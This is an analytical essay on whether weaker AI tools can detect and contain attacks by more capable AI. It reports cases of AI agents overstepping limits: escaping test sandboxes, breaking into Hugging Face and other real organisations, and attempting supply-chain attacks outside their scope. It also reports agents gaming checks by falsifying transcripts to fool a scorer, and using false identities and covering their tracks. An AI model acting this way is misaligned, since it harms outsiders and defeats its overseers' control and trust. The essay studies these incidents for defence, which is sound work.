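Capability tests measure what a model can do when told to attack, while Souly and colleagues tested whether a model would attack targets it had not been assigned. In their simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge. Its instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack, which did not include the internet. In most scenarios, the model started with a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity, were off.

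The researchers counted how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). However, GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. Astra sometimes created false identities to deceive the project's simulated developers, or sent them harmless contributions first.

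The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this behavior, so these rates do not estimate how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use. They may be too low even for the scenarios, since some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra astray in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The fall is large, but the evidence is weaker than 50 independent runs would be, because each scenario ran five times. The effective number of runs is roughly

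n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r were 0.5, the 50 runs would be worth only about 17 independent ones.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automated reply to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. In some of those runs, it had already noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

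Astra may also have attacked more readily because it suspected that the targets were simulated. Alignment auditors usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but in a simulated attack it could behave worse, because harming an imaginary company seems to do no damage. Astra sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. But its suspicions were unreliable. It once took a 64-character fingerprint for a fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase over earlier models this suspicion explained. They regard the behaviour as a failure to follow instructions whether or not the targets were real.

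The study is fairly encouraging as a test of a stronger system by other models, since it exposed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. But the researchers knew what to look for because other models had already done similar things to real organisations. AISI says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Tests that reached real organisations

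Anthropic reviewed its old test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests run with Irregular. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

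Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

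Anthropic sees this as tentative evidence that newer models respond better, though it notes that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is persuasive for the open connection and the models' initial false belief, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had recognised the truth. In two of its four runs, it had decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

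Other organisations have had similar problems. In August, Reuters reported, based on an article in The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. AISI itself had an incident in a test that deliberately allowed access to the live internet. Both were among the cases that prompted Souly and colleagues' study.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review. It promised to monitor test runs continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also began arranging an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own tests, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access.

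### What a safe test environment needs

Testing a model's ability to attack removes several barriers that normally protect the public. Evaluators switch off its safeguards to see its full ability, and they instruct it to attack. If the model treats its surroundings as simulated, it may also show less restraint. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. Those safeguards were absent, so preventing harm depended almost entirely on containment.

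The network itself has to block outside access, and somebody has to confirm this by checking every possible route before the test begins. Telling the model that it has no internet access does not contain it, and makes matters worse if the statement is wrong. AI can help with the checking. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI's engineers had current models search the institute's own research platform for configuration errors. This is a good use of models with narrow permissions, because an ordinary technician can confirm and correct the errors they report.

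Isolation also has to protect outsiders. Anthropic had kept its tests separate from its sensitive systems and its customers' data, but this did not protect the three organisations. Some details of the test also need checking against the real world, because in one of the incidents the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

The instructions should list what the model may attack, forbid everything else, and tell the model to stop if a target might be real. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this would prevent many attacks but not all. If the model asks for permission to go beyond the list, the automatic reply should be no, or the test should pause until a person answers. A general reply telling it to carry on is a poor default because the model can break into computers.

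Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in the company's own records. A simple alarm would probably have been enough for live monitoring, since no machine in a sealed test should connect to an outside address.

An agent can learn more about its testers than they expect without escaping its sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which a sandboxed open-source agent identified the institute by name and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity, even though AISI had taken some precautions against this. A more capable agent could use such information to deceive the people running the test.

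Running more tests gives better statistics but also more opportunities for an accident. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review reached real organisations. At that rate, the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1 per cent success rate would carry about a 1.3 per cent chance of at least one accident. However, four of the six runs came from a single test, so the risk evidently depends on how each test is set up. Simulating the whole network with a language model, as Souly and colleagues did, avoids most of this danger and works well for studying how a model chooses to behave. It is much less useful for measuring skill, because an invented server has no real flaws to find. Tests of skill therefore still need real software, and containment good enough for whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

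## Detecting and analysing an attack by a more capable system

Some attacks will get past patches, proofs and pre-release tests. The proposal then depends on its fourth premise, that weaker tools can detect and contain these attacks. Defenders have an advantage that testers lack, because an intruder has to act on the defenders' network, and most of those actions leave a record.

### From records to recovery

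Suppose an intruder has used the unchecked picture size to take over the web server that runs the image library. Like most machines, the server keeps records of logins, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. It should send a copy of each record elsewhere immediately, because an intruder who controls the server can alter anything on it.

A detection program compares the records with the server's usual behaviour and flags anomalies, such as a sudden request for the company's cloud passwords. Triage means deciding which of these flags deserve a person's attention. To contain a real intrusion, defenders disconnect the server and cancel every password and key it could have read. They then reconstruct what the intruder did, to find any other machines it took over, and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies.

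Ordinary programs have collected records and flagged anomalies for decades, and language models now do some of the work of triaging alerts and reconstructing attacks. Containment is harder to automate. According to *COHORT* (2026), defensive agents mostly operate in simulators or follow playbooks, which are fixed lists of responses. An agent following a playbook can disconnect a server within a second, but a false alarm then takes a working service offline, and an intruder who knew the playbook could trigger the shutdown on purpose.

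Triage is difficult because nearly all anomalies are harmless, so defenders have to combine weak signals. If the signals are independent,

odds of an intrusion after n signals = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where each L is how many times more common a signal is during an intrusion than at other times. Suppose a server has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an intruder in any given hour, and each signal is ten times as common during an intrusion. One signal raises the chance to about 1 in 10,000, which is hardly worth waking anyone for. Five signals raise it to about 50 per cent. But a routine software update might set off all five at once, and together they would then mean little more than one.

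Decoys can produce a much stronger signal. If defenders leave a fake password where no employee has any reason to use it, almost any attempt to use it points to an intruder. Checking for such an attempt takes no intelligence, so this is one of the few detection methods in which a very weak tool can catch a very strong attacker. It fails if the attacker recognises the decoy. Drawing on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, Rob T. Lee argues in a piece for the security training organisation SANS that AI agents can't easily tell real passwords and systems from fake ones, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

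### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. Agents running the models used previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might hold material about the test. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the research model doing most of it.

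OpenAI had already missed one chance to intervene. On 27 June, during an earlier ExploitGym run, a monitoring tool correctly reported that something was scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but underestimated what it meant, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package server had failed under the load, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were again using the server to communicate, and they soon found another way through it to the internet.

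Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's full report.

| July 2026 | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base outside |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | taking control of machines inside Hugging Face |
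| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

On the Saturday, the agents performed a recovered action every 11 seconds on average. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that they needed only 13 hours to gain administrator rights, partly because of an ordinary mistake. One shared account had far too many privileges, and its stolen credential gave access to several groups of machines at once. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders. A person could have found the same mistake, but might have spent weeks trying other things first, and somebody might have noticed in the meantime.

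Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses language models to triage its security records, and a combination of several signals exposed the attack. Later accounts agree that no alarm brought in the right people soon enough, but they differ on why. Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, which summarises a briefing by the defenders, says the systems raised alerts but rated them at the wrong level of urgency. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the AI connected the signals but did not alert the team on call, whereas noze reports that nothing connected them during the attack. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

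Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on the Monday, about four and a half days after the earliest agent action it recovered. It closed the flaws that had let them in and replaced credentials. According to Lee, it also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because the agents had left behind fragments of benchmark code that looked just like malicious software. Rebuilding is a crude remedy, but it is attractive against a more capable attacker largely because it doesn't require anyone to understand that attacker.

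The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They could also have changed the company's source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes. A hostile intruder with the same access could have done far more damage, so the small loss is only weak evidence that the defences worked.

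Hugging Face had detected, stopped and largely analysed the attack before OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. An alarm on 19 July had led OpenAI to files in which the agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two during its own response.

### Working out what the agents had done

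Hugging Face gave the records of 17,600 actions to AI agents, which rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to Evron's notes, it would otherwise have taken weeks. At two minutes per action, one person would need about 587 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks, to read the records.

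Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines for this analysis. The model had to do more than summarise, because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Once the defenders had reproduced the agents' key, they recovered four times as many from the same logs.

This is a success for a weaker model against stronger ones, and it makes sense that it came in reconstruction. The attack was over, so the agents could no longer change their methods in response, and the analysts could repeat any step that gave a strange result. Understanding an exploit that has already worked is also much easier than inventing it.

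It also helped that, while stopping the intrusion, the defenders retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside server that the agents had used as a base. Those logs contained commands that Hugging Face could match against its own records. Few intruders leave such logs behind, and the attack would have been much harder to analyse if the agents had deleted theirs or never kept any.

The agents probably didn't try very hard to hide from Hugging Face. They encrypted their traffic and cleaned up some traces, but left benchmark text throughout the records. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was behaving somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". Criminals have more reason to hide, and they are adopting the same technology. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig had reported what it considered the first fully autonomous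 ransomware attack (Fortune's first article on the intrusion, 2026).

GLM 5.2 is a general model with 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and Hugging Face ran a compressed version of it. It counts as narrow only because it was some months behind the best closed models on security tasks. The case therefore supports using a slightly older general model for forensics, but it provides almost no evidence about small or specialised models.

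Outside investigators then examined the attack from OpenAI's side, where they could read the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the package server and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

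Hugging Face inferred from the records it had that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Defenders can fix a vulnerability without knowing why an attacker used it, but misjudging the motive could lead them to guard the wrong files next time.

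The investigation also showed the limits of AI forensics. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". It used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access, about four times the estimated cost Evron gives for the attack, although the sum also covered experiments. Some errors went uncorrected for a while. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

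About 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the observed falsification was on a small scale. The agents had worked out how to falsify entries to improve their test scores, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. This is one of the report's most worrying findings for live defence, because every step after collection depends on the records. Defenders can protect themselves by recording activity outside the machine that the agent controls, as with the copies of the image server's logs.

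Analysts also need to trust the AI systems that assist them. One investigator wrote, in a post reproduced by The Code, that the team had no strong reason to think its AI assistants would sabotage the inquiry. That assumption is easier to defend for an older model from another company than for a copy of the model under investigation.

### When the defender's model refuses

Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 only after its staff had sent the attack records to leading commercial models and the providers' safety systems had blocked the requests. Those models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. A responder analysing an attack has to submit large amounts of real attack code and ask what it does, and an attacker who wants to improve that code would send much the same thing.

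The providers' position is reasonable because, as Cybersecurity News puts it, a prompt contains no reliable sign of who is asking. A model that explained every exploit to anyone who claimed to be a responder would give expert help to any criminal who made that claim. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The defenders complain that safeguards restricted them rather than the attackers. OpenAI had removed the attacking agents' safeguards for the test, but it believes that those on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The same general kind of safeguard that obstructed the cleanup might therefore have stopped the attack if it had been on.

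Providers can resolve part of this by checking who the customer is instead of trying to infer it from each request, as OpenAI now does for approved defenders through its Daybreak programme. This should help companies that are already approved, but one that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for approval. An intruder who has stolen a company's credentials might also be able to use its approved account, and the agents got much of their access at Hugging Face by stealing credentials.

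Running a model on the defender's own machines avoids refusals and keeps stolen passwords and attack code inside the company. Both Hugging Face and Lee advise choosing and testing one before an incident. But attackers can download the same model, and a small company may not have the hardware for one as large as GLM 5.2. A specialised model might be enough for some of the work. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* describes a model with 14 billion parameters, trained for about eight hours on ordinary hardware, that plans the response to an attack. According to an online summary, it outperforms frontier models. But Hugging Face also needed to decipher an unfamiliar exploit, which is a different skill from planning which machines to isolate.

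### AI defenders against AI attackers

One incident can't show how often AI defenders win. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. Each team had to protect a vulnerable machine and attack the other team's identical one. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents could log in to their team's machine with full control, while the attacking agents knew only their target's address.

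| Result for the 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained entry | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defence appears almost twice as successful as attack when services don't have to keep working. When they do, Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. With only 46 results, this does not show that they are equal, because the true rate behind the 23.9 per cent could plausibly be from about 14 to 38 per cent. The strictest measure is also rather hard on the defenders, because a machine that no intruder entered still counts as a failure if its defender repaired nothing.

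Both sides used the same model, so the matches don't directly test a weaker defender. They do show that much of the difficulty lies in stopping an attack without disrupting the system being defended. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* found the same problem when it tested specialised defenders over 134 simulated attacks. The agent that most limited the attacker's damage also caused the most disruption itself. Another version of that agent did best overall, largely because it switched off fewer machines.

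*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the premise. The researchers ran an AI attacker against several simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small security model that a company can run on its own machines. As an attacker, alias2-mini was nearly useless, capturing 1 of 27 flags on one network and none on another set. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which apparently makes the model, so independent replication would be welcome.

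On two of the simpler networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the researchers' best defensive arrangement reduced the attacker's captures from every flag to none. The small model protected flags as well as Opus 4.6 on these networks, and finished its initial repairs in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6. This is encouraging for the proposal, because a model with hardly any ability to attack could still defend. The small model knew the network, controlled machines from the start and could strengthen them before the attacker arrived, so much of its success was probably prevention rather than detection.

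A more realistic company network was harder to defend. Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45 per cent. The small model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus had left in place. But it never changed the passwords the attacker had stolen, and it locked itself out of its own system. Against the small model, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody defended the network.

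Replacing stolen passwords is a standard part of any response plan, and a simple script could have enforced it, so a better scaffold might have prevented one of the small model's two critical mistakes without making the model more capable. It is unclear how long such a defence would last, since the sessions on the simpler networks ended after an hour, while the agents at Hugging Face kept going for more than four days.

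## What secure software leaves open: people, money and faulty defenders

The small model that locked itself out of its own system was incompetent, but a defending tool can also be untrustworthy, miss the same flaws as the other tools, or be misled by an attacker. Even perfect tools would protect only software, so a general AI might still achieve its goals by working through people.

### Powerful enough to help

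The critic in the 2012 LessWrong thread doubted that specialised AI could compete with a rogue general AI. If nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, the critic argued, any AI powerful enough to compete would itself be rogue, and so useless for defence. A weaker tool might be safe but would be outmatched. The optimist replied that "powerful" could mean being good at a task or being able to make long-range plans, and that people might need their tools to have only the first ability.

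The critic assumes that a tool becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. How far this is true depends on what makes the tool narrow.

Tools with a narrow function avoid the dilemma most fully. A sound proof checker, for example, is harmless and still reliable against any attacker. But it can check only claims that somebody has stated exactly, and much of a network defender's work doesn't involve such claims.

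Security training is a less reliable way around this problem, because skill at finding flaws is itself dangerous. The small model alias2-mini was nearly useless as an attacker but defended simple networks well, so a model can be good at defense without being good at attack. But on the more realistic company network, it did no better than no defender, as the critic would have predicted.

Defenders can use a powerful model without trusting it if they restrict its permissions, as long as the sandbox holds. This works best when a simple tool can check the results, as AddressSanitizer does for memory errors. But checking the model's reports cannot reveal a flaw it deliberately left out. Live defence is harder still, because a model that can disconnect machines and cancel passwords has much of the access an intruder would want.

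Using a predecessor model avoids the dilemma only if a model can be capable enough to help without being a serious danger. GLM 5.2 seems to have met both conditions when it analysed the Hugging Face attack, but the range of ability that meets them may be narrow. Anthropic stopped relying on Claude Opus 4.6 alone to audit its successor, and the next model to serve as a predecessor will be one that people now consider dangerous.

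An AI that occasionally misbehaves can still be useful for defence if people can check and undo its work, so the critic was probably wrong to call unsafe AI useless. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from tests and made-up results. Models from the same developers have also found thousands of real flaws. This record is much less reassuring about an AI that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity, because its record would look the same until then.

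### When two tools miss the same flaws

Defenders who can't fully trust one tool might use two. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second checker adds nothing and the pair still misses 10 per cent. In general, if each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of r,

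share missed by both = m² + r·m(1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 per cent of flaws, more than five times as many as two independent checkers would.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to this correlation, because two accurate checkers agree most of the time anyway. The two in the example would agree on 82 per cent of flaws by chance, with both finding 81 per cent and both missing 1 per cent. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

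similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the checkers actually agree on 91 per cent of flaws, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. This is also the correlation between their misses, because the checkers are equally accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure for language models answering multiple-choice questions. The adapted version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, that chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3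 × 0.4, or 0.54. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same average confidence in the right answers as these two. A score of zero means that the models agree no more than chance, and a positive score means that they tend to make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 per cent to 41. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it is judging.

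In a comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had guessed at random among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

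Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. The judges overrated less accurate models that shared their mistakes. A predecessor judging its successor could therefore flag good work as faulty and approve errors that both models make.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models estimating quantities. At that level, 30 answers from different models are worth only

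30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59) ≈ 1.65

independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.7. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others in that study, whereas Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer made some difference.

None of these experiments involved looking for software flaws, and the correlations for that task could be lower. But AISLE's benchmark of 95 known flaws also suggests that models tend to miss the same ones. Even if each of its ten models had independently missed 70 per cent of the flaws, we would expect fewer than three to be missed by all of them (0.7¹⁰ × 95). The actual number was ten, presumably because some flaws are hard for all the models.

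A weaker model can still improve a stronger one if it has different knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, which was higher than the smaller models' accuracy. The gains were greatest where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes before this training.

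Defenders should therefore look for tools that fail for different reasons. A fuzzer finds flaws by running the program, so it does not make the mistakes a language model makes when reading code. A model, a fuzzer and a proof together are likely to protect a system better than three models, but even that mix would miss violations of a privacy rule that nobody had thought to specify.

### Defenders that believe the attacker

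A defending model has to read text that an attacker may have written, such as code comments, log entries and messages. That text can influence the model's judgement even if it contains no obvious trick.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same pieces of code while varying the supposed author's seniority, the wording of the task and the verdict of an earlier check. All eight changed some of their verdicts. Average susceptibility, which measures how far results moved between reassuring and alarming versions, was 33 per cent for the wording of the task, 24 per cent for the earlier verdict and 18 per cent for the author's seniority.

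Alarming information didn't make the models better at telling safe code from unsafe code. They caught more real flaws, but their false alarms rose by about as much, and they often called code vulnerable without identifying the flaw. The effect was generally larger for flaws that required an understanding of the code's meaning than for those with a recognisable pattern, which is unfortunate because weaker models already tend to miss these subtler flaws. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, so models with more room to reason might do better.

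*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on about 1,000 code changes that reintroduced known flaws under misleading descriptions. Reviewers built on closed models did much better than those built on open-weight models. Even so, for one common type of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the real security problem in only 30 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 20 per cent. The test was deliberately hard, because it kept only changes that had fooled at least one of two weaker reviewers, and the reviewers' instructions did not mention security.

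Developers can reduce the problem by removing authors' names, descriptions and earlier verdicts before a model reads the code. A network defender can't remove the attacker's text from logs, because that text is part of the evidence. Simple tools are much harder to mislead with such text. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on the author's job title, and an alarm on a decoy password goes off when someone uses the password, whatever the intruder has written in the log.

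### How persuasive AI is

An attacker can also write to people, and employees can hand over access that no software flaw would provide. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared general AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. Many of them could win prizes of up to £1,000. A separate group discussed a neutral topic with an AI, and the table shows each shift in opinion relative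 to that group's.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

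The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a lot for an AI that needs lasting political support but much less for one that needs a password, because an employee's later regret doesn't undo the disclosure.

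Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from breaking an employer's rules or buying equipment for a stranger. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and the persuaders were strangers to them. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people by text better than skilled humans can, but only weak evidence about whether it could recruit an accomplice.

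### The maintainer who refused

A test at AISI in July 2026 showed what an agent might try when it turns to people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two cyber ranges. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

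Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 9 runs are not independent evidence of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools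 to run the contents.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its automated monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. The maintainer's judgement, rather than the alarm, kept the code out of the project.

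The test's design partly explains the behaviour. Some instructions contained an error that made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and it was not told to leave real people alone. But the agent also went beyond the task in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests, so the public account rests largely on the institute's own investigation. AISI plans an independent review with METR.

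The refusal is encouraging, but open-source maintainers expect to examine code from strangers. An accountant or receptionist may have less reason to suspect a polite request. An agent can also approach many people at once and needs only one to agree.

### Money and hired help

False identities and malicious code leave signs of wrongdoing, but an AI that simply earned money, as the critic in the 2012 thread imagined, might not. It could use that money to rent a computer even if every machine in the world were secure.

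Kruel replied in 2012 that money would turn into power too slowly to go unnoticed. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden takeover through commerce, but an AI would need much less money just to keep running. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $11 an hour, so one copy working continuously would cost roughly $8,000 a month, which a small business could earn. However, a model whose parameters are secret would have to copy them out of its developer's systems before it could pay to run itself, so computer security would still matter.

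It no longer looks safe to assume, as Kruel did, that an AI's makers would find such a plan by inspecting its algorithms. AISI had the full records of its July test and still could not establish what the agent believed about its targets. Outsiders may also fail to notice, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its own testing incidents had spotted the intrusions.

The optimist's suggestion to strengthen financial auditing is more promising because it doesn't depend on working out what an AI is thinking. To use money, an AI needs an account, a way to receive payments and somebody willing to trade with it, and each of these can leave a record. Narrow AI could search those records for suspicious payments, or for supposedly separate customers who write alike and are active at the same times. Banks could also delay unusually large transfers until a person has confirmed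 them by another route, which would reduce the AI's speed advantage.

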